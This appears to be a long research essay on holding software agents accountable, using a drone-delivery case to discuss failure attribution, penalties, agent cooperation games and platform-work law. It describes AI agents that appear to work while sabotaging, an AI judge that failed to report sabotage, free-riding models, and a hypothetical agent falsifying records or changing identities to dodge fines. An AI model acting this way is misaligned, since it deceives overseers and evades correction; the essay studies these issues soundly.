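In the trading firm, votes were much less accurate when the agents first read one another's reports. Accuracy with DeepSeek fell by 49 percentage points, to about 36 per cent. The firm's data feed contained a strange but harmless error, financial results from the future, and most of the reports mentioned it. Agents that had read the reports usually kept their own suspect but also named the analyst who had handled the feed, who then received as many votes as the real culprit. Letting the agents question one another recovered some of the lost accuracy, but never enough to match independent votes.

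S should therefore collect the accounts of C, D and H before any of them hears the others. The result doesn't count against the debating phase itself, because agents in the experiment questioned one another and then all voted, whereas S would be a single questioner making its own decision.

The experiment also shows where self-examination fails. When the planted fault was an agent that appeared to do its job while undermining it, the group in the version with questioning identified that agent in only 3 of 51 runs. In a simulated clinic, agents running on two of the three models almost never blamed the patient's parent for faults in which the parent was involved. The single judge had a different bias. When the fault involved the agent that made the first diagnosis, the judge named the right components in only 3 of 180 trials and typically blamed a later agent or nobody.

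All the agents in these tests worked for one team, and none had anything to lose by being found at fault. In an open system, the carrier and the drone's operator might each instruct their agents to vote to blame somebody else. The method would need testing under those conditions before an exchange could rely on it.

### Failures that no single agent contains

Some failures are not any one agent's fault. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe vehicles that receive the warning "slow down due to road conditions" and interpret it differently. Each interpretation may be sensible, but vehicles that slow down by different amounts can endanger one another. In another example, the plan that two agents agree on depends on which of them proposes first, even though everything else is the same. They also describe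 how something one agent made up can become accepted as fact when others repeat it.

The delivery is an example of this kind of failure if we leave out H. D's 60-minute rule would work well with a carrier that checks on its drones, and C's habit of waiting for news would work well with a drone that reports every closure, but the rule and the habit don't work together. Changing either would have saved the delivery, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, although neither agent broke a rule. C has nobody to blame in such a case, but the agreement between the carrier and the operator about who tells whom still needs fixing.

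This is different from a failure with several culprits, which researchers have at least begun to measure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues planted one or more faults in the simulated clinic. Their full method, using DeepSeek, was right in 68 per cent of cases with one fault and 29 per cent of cases with more than one. No other model did better on the cases with more than one fault.

A method that must name one agent and one step will give a wrong answer whenever the fault lies in how agents' actions combine. Nian and colleagues suggest that when agents jointly produce a result, an auditor should recover a network of who influenced whom instead of a single chain of delegation. Such a network would show that D's rule and C's habit combined at the same handoff. Somebody would still have to judge whether that combination was reasonable, and neither agent is likely to raise the question in its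 account, since each did what it was supposed to do.

### What C may infer

C has better grounds for some conclusions than for others, depending on what it holds.

| What C has | What C may conclude | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| D's account alone | What D says its reasons were, which gives C something to check | Whether those were the reasons, and what D left out |
| A tamper-evident log alone | Which messages D sent and when, and whether that broke a precise rule | Why D acted as it did, and whether another act would have saved the delivery |
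| Both, and they agree | That D's story is consistent with the recorded facts | Whether the reason D gave made any difference |
| Both, and they conflict | That the account or the log entry is wrong, and where to ask next | Whether D lied, made a mistake or recorded the wrong thing |
| Both, and re-runs of D's decision | Whether the reason D gave changes what D does | Whether the re-runs resemble the original situation closely enough |

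The third row is easy to overrate because a language model that can read its own log can write an account that fits every entry, whether or not the account is true. A reply that is valid in Cranefield and colleagues' sense can also mislead C if the trace contains reasons that the model made up. Agreement between the account and the log is stronger evidence if D gave its account before seeing the log and mentioned something that C could confirm elsewhere, such as the dispatcher's closure time.

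Only the method in the last row tests a cause directly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that goes back to one step of a run, has the agent make that choice again many times, and measures how the results change. The tool also estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. So far, it has been checked on artificial cases with known answers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that claims about why agents fail require such re-runs.

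Suppose the operator re-runs D's decision 100 times with the 60-minute limit and 100 times with a 30-minute limit. If D reports the closure in 3 of the 60-minute runs and 95 of the 30-minute runs, the limit mattered and D's account was right about it. If D stays silent in nearly all the runs with either limit, the rule it cited had no effect. A single re-run with each limit wouldn't be enough, because a language model's choices are partly random.

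C can't do this alone in an open system, because it needs the operator to keep a copy of D as it was at 16:20, with everything D knew, and to run it honestly. H is a person and can't be run again, so for H's part C has only the account, the log and a judgment about what people in H's position usually do.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

Most existing studies test accounts and logs separately. A better experiment would use teams of agents with different owners, plant a known cause of failure in each run, and repeat the run to confirm that the cause was decisive. Some planted causes should be combinations, such as two rules that cause a failure only together. Account-takers would then investigate the same failures with the accounts alone, the logs alone, or both.

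The researchers should score the remedies as well as the verdicts, by applying each proposed remedy and rerunning the task on new cases. An account-taker that blames the wrong step but repairs the system has done most of what Baldoni and colleagues want, and more than one that names the right agent but changes nothing useful.

In half of the runs, the account-givers should also have a reason to mislead, such as an owner who loses money if the inquiry finds them at fault. If account-takers with both kinds of evidence did no better than those with logs alone, the forensic researchers would be right to concentrate on records, and teaching agents to explain themselves would add little to an inquiry. If accounts led to better remedies even when the agents had a reason to mislead, Cranefield and Oren would have good evidence that questioning is worth the effort. Accounts might also help only when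 the agents had nothing to lose, and then an exchange would have to choose between getting honest accounts and attaching consequences to them.

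## Whether penalties belong to accountability and work on software agents

Attaching consequences to an agent's account of its actions makes sense only if they change how agents behave. There is little evidence so far on whether they do, and researchers disagree about whether an arrangement without consequences counts as accountability.

### Whether an agent that nobody can punish is accountable

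*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) makes punishment part of its definition of accountability. An entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it breaks the policy, there is some chance that it "is, or could be, punished". The paper is about computer security, where the usual approach is to stop people from breaking rules. That approach fails when nobody can tell in advance who will misuse something. A publisher selling a digital book can't distinguish a pirate from an honest reader, so it puts the same technical restrictions on both. With printed books, publishers can instead sue people who make illegal copies on a large scale.

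Penalties have a long history in political accountability. Cranefield and Oren describe how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win its confidence. An official who failed could be tried, and the jury could impose exile or death.

Chopra and Singh object that accountability and punishment are different. For example, a hospital might reward a nurse who saved a patient's life in an emergency by giving a drug without authorisation. They regard punishment and reward as ways of applying accountability, and leave both out of its definition.

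The nurse's case is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the definition requires only that the hospital could punish the nurse. Feigenbaum and colleagues say that petty criminals remain accountable even if the police leave them alone to protect a larger investigation. But suppose the hospital's rules forbid punishing anyone who saves a life in this way. The nurse then could not be punished, but the hospital would still want an explanation, if only to check that there was an emergency.

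A defender of the punishment view could write the exception into the rule, so that the nurse didn't break it. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues describe such a rule for doctors in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*. A doctor who comes across another practice's patient in an emergency can open the patient's records by giving a medical ID and a brief reason, and the practice audits these requests later. Somebody still has to judge whether each emergency was real, so honest doctors owe an explanation even though they have done nothing punishable. Chopra and Singh therefore seem right that the duty to explain doesn't depend on a possible penalty.

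Fox takes a middle position and counts answerability without penalties as accountability, but only of a "soft" kind. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, he also warns that publicity works through shame, so it does not affect the shameless. Letting others see what software does may therefore not be enough to make it behave better.

The definition of accountability affects what a designer builds. If accountability requires punishment, the city exchange needs deposits, lasting identities and agents that have something to lose. If it requires only answers, the exchange needs good records and rules about replying. The definition also determines whether the drone's agent D is accountable in its original form. D compared a 45-minute delay with a 60-minute limit and sent no report. D could answer for its silence, but a fine of $50 or $5,000 couldn't have deterred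 it, because the comparison would have stayed the same until somebody edited the limit.

Feigenbaum and colleagues themselves suggest that "deterrence" may be a better word for the general idea. Using separate words seems sensible, because "accountability" can keep its ordinary connection with giving an account, and whether penalties deter software becomes a question for experiments.

### When a loss counts as punishment

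Deterrence still requires a clear idea of what a penalty is. For Feigenbaum and colleagues, punishment leaves violators worse off than they would have been if they hadn't committed the violation. To make the comparison, one takes the history of events, removes the violation and everything it caused, and keeps all the unrelated luck:

expected benefit (violation, luck, penalty) < expected benefit (luck alone)

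Suppose D now tries to earn as much as it can for its operator. The exchange requires a battery check before every flight. D skips one and uses the time for an extra delivery worth $10. Later that day, it wins an unrelated job worth $100, and then the exchange fines it.

| Fine | With the violation | Without the violation | Is it punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 + 100 − 50 = $60 | $100 | Yes |
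| $5 | 10 + 100 − 5 = $105 | $100 | No |

In the first row, D ends the day $60 richer, but the exchange has still punished it. In the second row, D paid a fine but still profited from breaking the rule, so the fine worked like a fee. The definition also requires the loss to result from D's breaking a rule. If the exchange raised everyone's charges by $50, D would be worse off, but the increase would not be a punishment for skipping the check.

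Some punishment happens without anyone imposing it. Suppose the exchange auctions a landing slot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid, and its rules tell agents to bid what the slot is worth to them. The slot is worth $20 to D, but D bids $30 and a rival bids $25. D wins, pays $25 and loses $5. If it had bid $20, as the rules say, it would have lost the auction and paid nothing. Nobody else can tell that D broke the rule. Feigenbaum and colleagues count D as accountable here, but that is a very broad use of the word, since D gives no account and there is nobody to receive one.

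Their definition is more useful when an account-taker doesn't know who it is dealing with. They discuss a proposal by the computer scientist Butler Lampson for deterring spam, in which an unknown sender attaches a promise to give a dollar to charity if the recipient clicks a link. A company that expects to earn $500 from 10,000 messages will lose money if more than 500 recipients click. The recipients don't need to know who the company is, because a third party they trust has guaranteed the payment. An exchange could use the same method to let strangers' agents do business with each other.

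### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty can meet this definition and still fail to deter. An agent that simply compares expected gains and losses will comply if:

detection probability × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If D gains $10 by skipping a check and the exchange catches one skipped check in five, the penalty must exceed $10 / 0.2 = $50 to make skipping unprofitable on average. With a penalty of $20, D would still make an average profit of $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $6 per skipped check. D would still be accountable in Feigenbaum and colleagues' sense, because it loses more than it gained whenever the exchange catches it. They leave open whether a definition should require a higher chance of punishment, such as one half.

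The threshold moves if the details change.

| Situation | Condition, with penalty *F* | *F* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange detects one breach in five | 0.2*F* > 10 | $50 |
| It detects half of all breaches | 0.5*F* > 10 | $20 |
| It detects one in five and also takes back the $10 | 0.2(*F* + 10) > 10 | $40 |
| It detects one in five, but also wrongly fines 5 per cent of flights that had a check | (0.2 − 0.05)*F* > 10 | $66.67 |

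The last row matters because current methods for finding which agent in a team is at fault often name the wrong one. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, since an agent that may be fined even when it complies gains less by complying. If the exchange were as likely to fine a compliant agent as a violator, no fine would be large enough to deter violations, and raising it would only do more harm to innocent agents.

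Detection may also depend on other agents reporting what they see, and the AI judge in Anthropic's simulated sabotage experiments failed to report what it saw. If half of the agents that noticed skipped battery checks failed to report them, the detection probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the necessary penalty would double to $100.

A large penalty gives D a reason to hide what it did, and hiding it can lower the chance of detection. If the exchange catches one breach in five, a $60 fine deters D because the expected penalty of $12 (0.2 × $60) is more than the $10 D gains by skipping the check. If D can falsify its battery records at no cost and halve its chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to $6 and skipping the check becomes profitable again.

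The exchange could respond by charging less for breaches that agents report themselves. Suppose D can't falsify its records, and the fine is $60 for a breach the exchange discovers but $11 for one D reports. D still has no reason to skip a check deliberately, because the $11 fine is more than the $10 it would gain. If it misses a check by accident, it has a reason to report it, because $11 is less than the $12 it can expect to pay if it keeps quiet. In theory, the exchange can get honest accounts and still deter breaches. But the lower fine has to be between $10 and $12, and an exchange will rarely know gains and detection rates that precisely.

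### New names, restarts and copies

An agent that can abandon its identity doesn't have to pay the whole penalty. If D can leave the exchange without paying its fine and rejoin under a new name for $2, it will never lose much more than $2, however large the fine. Its expected loss is then 0.2 × $2 = $0.40, far below the $10 it gains by skipping a check.

The exchange could require a deposit of more than $50 from every new member. This would restore the original threshold, but an honest operator with 1,000 drones would have to tie up more than $50,000 before its first delivery. It would be cheaper to give new members only jobs on which breaking a rule gains them less than $0.40. Agents with a good record would get better jobs, and would lose access to them if they started again under a new name. The value of that access would have to exceed $50 before the exchange gave an agent jobs on which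 it could gain $10 by cheating.

The harm from losing reputation also builds up over time. If suspension costs D $5 a day in lost profits, the total loss exceeds $50 only after ten days. An agent whose operator plans to run it for only one day loses at most $5.

If D learns from experience, a penalty may teach it to stop skipping checks, but that lesson is lost if its operator restarts it from a copy saved before the penalty. The penalty can influence the restored copy only if the copy knows about it before acting, for instance because its instructions state the fine.

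It is also unclear which copies to penalise. If the operator runs 100 copies of D and the exchange suspends only the one it caught, the other 99 will keep behaving the same way. Suspending all 100 would be a much stronger deterrent and would stop the same fault from recurring elsewhere. But if other operators use the same software, a rule against all copies would also ground drones whose owners did nothing wrong.

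Unlike a fine, suspension can work without influencing the agent's choices. Cranefield and Oren note that Lindberg counts taking back an account-giver's authority as a sanction. An agent that has lost access to medicine deliveries can't endanger another delivery, even if it doesn't care about the loss. This works only while the exchange can recognise the agent, so suspension is also weaker when agents can easily get new names.

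### Who pays for enforcement

An agent that punishes a rule-breaker usually gives something up to do it, while everyone benefits if the rule-breaker improves, so each agent would prefer that others do the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what language-model agents do in this position, using a public goods game in which players choose how much to put into a shared pool that benefits them all.

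Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group that allowed penalties and rewards or one that didn't. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

Agents in the group with penalties also received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent 1 token, while each token spent on punishment took 3 away. If nobody spent tokens on rewards or punishment, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

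Suppose that all seven agents join this group and six contribute 20 tokens each, while one contributes nothing. The free-rider keeps its 20 tokens and loses only its own share of what they would have produced:

20 − (1.6 × 20) / 7 ≈ 15.4

The others can cancel this gain by spending six tokens on punishment, which take away 18. If each of them spends one token and the free-rider then starts to contribute, each punisher gets about 4.6 tokens back in every later round. An agent does even better if it spends nothing and the other five spend a token each, but then the free-rider loses only 15 tokens and still comes out slightly ahead.

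Punishment also reduces the group's total. Spending six tokens to take away 18 removes 24 from the group. A free-rider that reforms adds 12 tokens a round, so the group gains only if the free-rider then contributes for more than two rounds. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another and leave the total unchanged.

### What language-model agents did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared their agents with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The last four rows of the table show reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

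| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with penalties | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9%, in the final rounds | 1.66 | Almost none, in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
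| o3-mini, medium reasoning setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike people, who punished more often. Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed the most, used almost no punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or simply favor positive interactions.

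The low ratios don't settle whether penalties work on software agents. The Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o agents had little reason to punish anyone because none of them were free-riders. Many of the o1-mini agents that did free-ride were presumably in the other group, where nobody could punish them. The experiment shows that some models cooperate without needing punishment, but it gives little evidence about whether punishment would improve the ones that don't.

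One free-riding o1-mini agent explained that it could earn the most by contributing nothing, because the group without penalties had no means of enforcing cooperation. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed were more likely to appeal to game theory than those in cooperative groups, by 32 percentage points. A penalty could in principle deter agents that reason this way. But the agents could choose their group, and o1-mini chose the one without penalties 72 per cent of the time. Likewise, if an exchange imposes strict penalties, the agents it most needs to restrain could leave for a more lenient competitor.

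These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Because of the cost, the researchers ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each, but they ran the other models five times. They also gave the agents new identifiers in every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer to testing whether penalties work, because it compares the same kind of game with and without punishment. The chance to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered those of language-model agents.

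One reason may be that the punishment fell on the wrong agents, since those that contributed more also received more punishment. In terms of the deterrence condition, this is like an exchange that fines compliant drones more often than drones that skip their checks. A larger fine would then give drones a stronger reason to skip them.

The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 for models of every size. This removes one drawback of enforcement, since punishing another agent is unlikely to provoke revenge. But it could also mean that the agents barely react to punishment at all.

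Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer leaving enforcement to somebody else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in three simulated environments discussed what rules to adopt. In 30 runs, they often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would apply. They never proposed that agents should pay to punish one another, although a rule of this kind did emerge when the researchers evolved rules instead of having agents discuss them.

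The agents' preference may be a good one, because if an exchange pays for enforcement out of membership fees, every member who benefits helps pay for it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts such a scheme, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, to a simulated marketplace. One program monitors the market for signs of collusion, and another imposes escalating penalties. But the scheme requires everyone to trust whoever runs these programs, which may be difficult when the members are competitors.

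### A supervisor that changes the rewards

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested central enforcement on a larger scale. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do, looks for changes that suggest a harmful pattern, and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. A supervisor then intervenes against the agents that contributed most by changing their rewards, modifying the policies by which they choose actions, or restricting their communication.

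All the evidence comes from simulation. Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two tasks, mostly with up to 100 agents, of which as many as 10 per cent misbehaved deliberately. He compared his system with agents trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method without a supervisor. His system reduced the share of interactions that violated a norm in 96 per cent of the 324 combinations of conditions. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent, so a violation rate of 20 per cent would fall to 17.6 per cent. The agents' overall welfare hardly changed, and the effects on inequality were mixed.

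When 10 per cent of the agents misbehaved, the agent that the supervisor ranked as most responsible was the culprit 97 per cent of the time. The supervisor typically took 71 steps to notice a violation.

Alqithami also proves a theorem that resembles the deterrence condition. If the average "cost" of intervening is greater than a violator's expected gain, the long-run share of violating interactions will settle below 100 per cent. This is a weak guarantee, since a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it. The theorem also compares the wrong quantities for deterrence, which depends on what D loses. Alqithami's "cost" includes the computing time and messages that the supervisor uses, and D won't be deterred by what the exchange spends on investigating it.

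We can learn little from these results about penalties in an open system. Alqithami's agents learn by maximising a reward, so a supervisor that changes the reward directly changes what they learn. A carrier wouldn't let an exchange change its agents' rewards, let alone rewrite their policies. A fine described in a language-model agent's instructions works differently again, because it is only one more piece of information for the agent to weigh.

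Penalties may also sometimes be unnecessary. Alqithami cites work by Tzeng and colleagues in which agents enforced norms faster with explicit messages or hints to one another than with sanctions alone. If that holds for language-model agents, C might achieve more by explaining to D why medicine is urgent than by demanding a fine.

### What would show that a penalty works

Games make deterrence easy to study because the researchers set the payoffs and know exactly who contributed what. To find out whether penalties change later conduct elsewhere, an exchange could run a trial on real deliveries. It would randomly divide the operators into three groups:

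- In the comparison group, skipping a battery check has no consequences.
- In the explanation group, an agent that the exchange catches has to explain itself.
- In the penalty group, the agent has to explain itself and also pays a fine.

The exchange would investigate all three groups equally often, so a difference between the explanation group and the penalty group would show the effect of the fine.

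The exchange would have to measure breaches separately from the investigations that lead to fines, for example through sensors in the batteries that the agents can't read or alter. Otherwise, a fall in discovered breaches might only mean that the agents had become better at hiding them. The exchange should also track every agent, including those that left or came back under another name. If the worst agents moved to another exchange, the average would improve without any agent changing its conduct.

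The exchange would also need to know whether the fines changed the behaviour of the agents or of their owners. To test this, the operators could agree not to update the software for the first month. If breaches fell during that month, the agents themselves were responding to the fines. A fall that came only after the operators had updated the software would mean that the fines had influenced people. That would still be useful to the exchange, but it would support the sceptics' view that only people and organisations can be deterred.

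The exchange could also test whether agents respond to the expected cost of a fine, as the deterrence condition assumes. A $24 fine that they pay half the time and a $120 fine that they pay a tenth of the time both have an expected cost of $12. If agents complied under one and not the other, the exchange couldn't rely on the condition to set its fines.

To detect a fall in skipped checks from 10 to 5 per cent by the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 430 flights in each group, and several times as many if flights by the same operator tend to be alike. The exchange should also compare the agents' explanations with the sensor data. If agents in the explanation group skipped as few checks as those in the penalty group, and gave more honest accounts, the exchange would do better without the fines.

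## Whether people can be made to answer to software agents

The clearest broken promise in the delivery is by H, a person, who promised to notify the software agent C of any closure within 5 minutes but took 30. Cranefield and Oren allow for a person having to answer to software, but their earthquake story includes no example. Whether a person should ever have to explain a decision to a program is contentious, because H, unlike C, has a job to lose.

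### Where C's standing over H comes from

C may be asking on behalf of its principal, the carrier. In that case, H's promise is to the carrier, and C passes on the carrier's question much as a secretary would. C can ask only about things the carrier could ask about directly. If the carrier replaces C tomorrow, the new program can still ask H about today's closure.

A rule of the organisation could also create the duty. Suppose the city exchange employs H and tells its dispatchers to answer questions from members' agents about closures. H would then have to answer C even without having promised the carrier anything. This is convenient for the exchange, but H may only be able to refuse the rule by leaving the job.

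H could instead agree to be questioned. H and the carrier would settle what C may ask about, how far back its questions may go and how quickly H must reply, as Cranefield and colleagues propose for software. H could also attach conditions under the ADOPT principles of Baldoni and colleagues. For example, H might accept the 5-minute limit only while watching 15 drones or fewer. If the exchange then gave H 40 drones, H could tell C that this condition had been broken.

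An agreement of this kind gives C the strongest standing, because H has accepted both the duty and its limits. Standing that comes only from an employer's rule is weaker, since the exchange could write a rule that no dispatcher can keep.

### Why H should have to answer

H and C depend on each other. H needs to know that C's drones will respect a closure, and may want an explanation if a drone doesn't. C needs to know about closures in time to send a van. If H could question C but C could never question H, H could impose costs on carriers without having to justify them.

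The hospital that Chopra and Singh discuss had a similar imbalance of power between people. Inpatient Access had complete authority over bed assignments, which left the clinical staff feeling powerless. After conflicts over beds, charge nurses withheld information, refused transfers and delayed discharges to avoid new admissions. Chopra and Singh propose making Inpatient Access answer to the departments for keeping its assignments within reasonable limits. The same reasoning applies to a dispatcher who can close a route and to software that assigns work to people, so it supports making people answer to software agents as well as the reverse.

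C may also be the only party that notices the lapse. Suppose the exchange sends 2,000 closure notices a day and 1 per cent of them, or 20, are late. A manager who checks 40 at random will find a late one on only about one day in three. The carriers' agents can compare every notice they receive with the time of the closure. Without these agents, a carrier's staff would see a late delivery but might never connect it with H.

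Dispatchers may find a question from software easier to accept than one from a rival's manager. Cranefield and Oren cite research on trust in government suggesting that controls support trust when they are impersonal and follow rules. A program that asks every dispatcher the same question after every late notice fits that description, though dispatchers may not react to software the way citizens react to public agencies.

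### What H could object to

C uses almost no resources to ask a question, but H has to spend time answering it. If 200 carriers' agents each ask about the same closure and each reply takes 2 minutes, H will spend 400 minutes replying, which is most of an eight-hour shift. An agent that considers only its own resources has no reason to ask fewer questions. The exchange could solve this by combining the 200 questions into one, but only if it takes H's time into account.

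H could also object that C can't understand an excuse. Cranefield and Oren describe how Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, two scholars of public accountability, distinguish two traditions. Managerial accountability grew out of auditing, in which someone uses clear standards to check whether accounts are accurate. Political accountability calls for persuasive accounts, because people may disagree about what would justify an action. C can easily check whether 30 minutes is more than 5. But if H replies that two drones were about to collide, someone has to decide whether saving them justified the delay, which requires knowing what a good dispatcher would have done.

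Professions have traditionally left such decisions to peers. Day and Klein describe professionals who answer only to colleagues in their own associations, which police members' competence. A language-model agent could read H's excuse and write a reasonable reply, but it might have no experience of a control room where three alarms go off at once. Its only evidence would be H's account and the sensor records. Chopra and Singh accept overload as a legitimate reason for a hospital department's failure to keep its patients in good order, but a program that records only response times would not detect the overload.

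Finally, H may have nobody to appeal to. If C rejects the excuse and lowers H's reliability score, other carriers' agents may rely on that score without knowing what H said. The carrier doesn't employ H, so its staff may feel no duty to hear a complaint. H could end up with worse shifts because of a judgment that no person made, and H would still look at fault in the log.

The exchange can reduce the burden of questions by limiting how many it passes on. The objections about excuses and appeals apply mainly to letting C judge H and act on its judgment.

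### Work that software already directs

Many couriers and drivers are already assigned jobs by software that also monitors their work and may influence their pay, which is known as algorithmic management. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, in which over 40 per cent of platform workers reported intrusive monitoring, limited autonomy and "gamification" (points, levels or challenges built into the work).

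Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes interviews in which some workers said that ratings, bonuses and other algorithmic pressure had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. It also cites a French survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. A 2026 study from the Technical University of Dresden estimated that riders had an average of almost one traffic accident a year, and that new riders had about five.

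These figures show that people do dangerous, badly paid work under software, but not how much of the harm comes from the software. Low pay could explain the long hours, and inexperience presumably explains some of the accidents in the first year. To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would need to compare these riders with similar riders under human dispatchers.

The workers' complaints also concern a different arrangement from the one between C and H. A rating can fall without anyone asking the rider what happened. The rider is then judged and penalised without the information and debating phases, in which an excuse could help. The complaints are good evidence against letting software penalise people without hearing them, but much weaker evidence against letting it ask them a question.

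### How an expected audience changes people

Psychologists have studied for decades how people think when they expect to justify themselves to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Hall (2015) cites the review for the finding that accountability can both reduce and amplify cognitive biases. Hall also lists harms that other researchers found, such as wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and worse outcomes for employees with abusive supervisors.

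Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the review, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. People become more self-critical when, before making up their minds, they expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tests a model that predicts that people who know their audience's views, and haven't yet committed themselves, will save effort by taking a position the audience will accept. Someone who doesn't know the audience's views has to consider several possible objections.

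C would be a poor audience by these standards. H knows that C compares two times, may not respect C's judgment, and has to explain something that has already happened. H could therefore satisfy C by sending every notice within 5 minutes but leaving out how long the closure will last. The carriers would then know less than before, even though C's records would show an improvement.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with an AI audience. People doing a real work task online were told whether an AI or a human would evaluate their work. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality for the amount they produced, whether humans or language models graded it. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, but this didn't appear to explain the differences in quantity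 or quality.

Human audiences distort behaviour too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when the human-resources manager evaluating them could see how much they relied on it. They had some reason for caution, because when workers later acted as evaluators, they took off 1.08 points for every three additional AI recommendations a colleague had followed, more than they took off for a wrong answer. The study also found strong evidence of this penalty when it analysed 93 evaluators individually. People seem to adapt to whoever will judge them, so replacing C with a human manager would change which distortions occur without removing them all.

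Whether H accepts a finding is also likely to depend on what C is judging. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, reports that people generally accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for moral evaluation or criminal justice. H may therefore accept C's finding that the notice was 25 minutes over the limit, but not its finding that the delay was inexcusable.

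None of these experiments had people explain a past failure to a software agent that could reply. In a closer test, dispatchers would have to answer for sending notices late, either to software, to a person, or to software whose decisions they could appeal to a person. Researchers could then compare how honest the accounts were and how useful and prompt the later notices were.

### What the law lets software decide about a worker

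Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. If a driver gets jobs through a carrier's app and a software agent concludes that the driver is unreliable, the agent could recommend a suspension, but a person would have to decide on it.

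The case is less clear if C only moves the driver down the queue for the next job. Losing one job probably isn't equivalent to a suspension, though losing most jobs for a month might be. Either way, the driver could demand an explanation under Article 11, which covers any decision an automated system takes or supports.

Article 11 contains much of the accountability process described earlier, but the company gives the account. The platform must explain its decision and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must take steps to prevent similar decisions.

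The deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. The platform has two weeks to reply from when it receives the request, but the two weeks for correction start when it makes the decision. A driver who asks for a review 10 days after a decision may have to wait until day 24 for a reply, although the platform should have corrected any wrongful decision by day 14.

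Article 7 of the Directive also forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data on workers' emotional states or private conversations, or to collect data about them while they are off duty. C could ask the driver why the van was late, but the carrier couldn't have C analyse the driver's voice for signs of stress.

California took a narrower approach with SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Section 1522 of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If an employer relies primarily on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

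| | EU Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People who work through digital platforms. The rules on algorithmic management also cover people without an employment contract, but Article 11 excludes those who count as "business users" under another EU law | Employees |
| What the worker can get | An explanation, a contact person, written reasons for serious decisions, and a review | If the employer relied primarily on software: a written notice, a human contact and a description of the worker's own data |
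| Penalties | Fines up to the limits in EU data-protection law for breaches of Articles 7 to 11, and national penalties | A civil penalty of $500 per violation, and court action |
| Position in December 2026 | Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026 | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that in 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill, which would also have covered independent contractors and decisions such as hiring, promotion and job assignment.

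In practice, neither law yet protects most of the people it is meant for. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the EU deadline. Europinione names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A directive generally can't be used against a private company until a state has written it into national law, so couriers in the other states may have to wait for protection.

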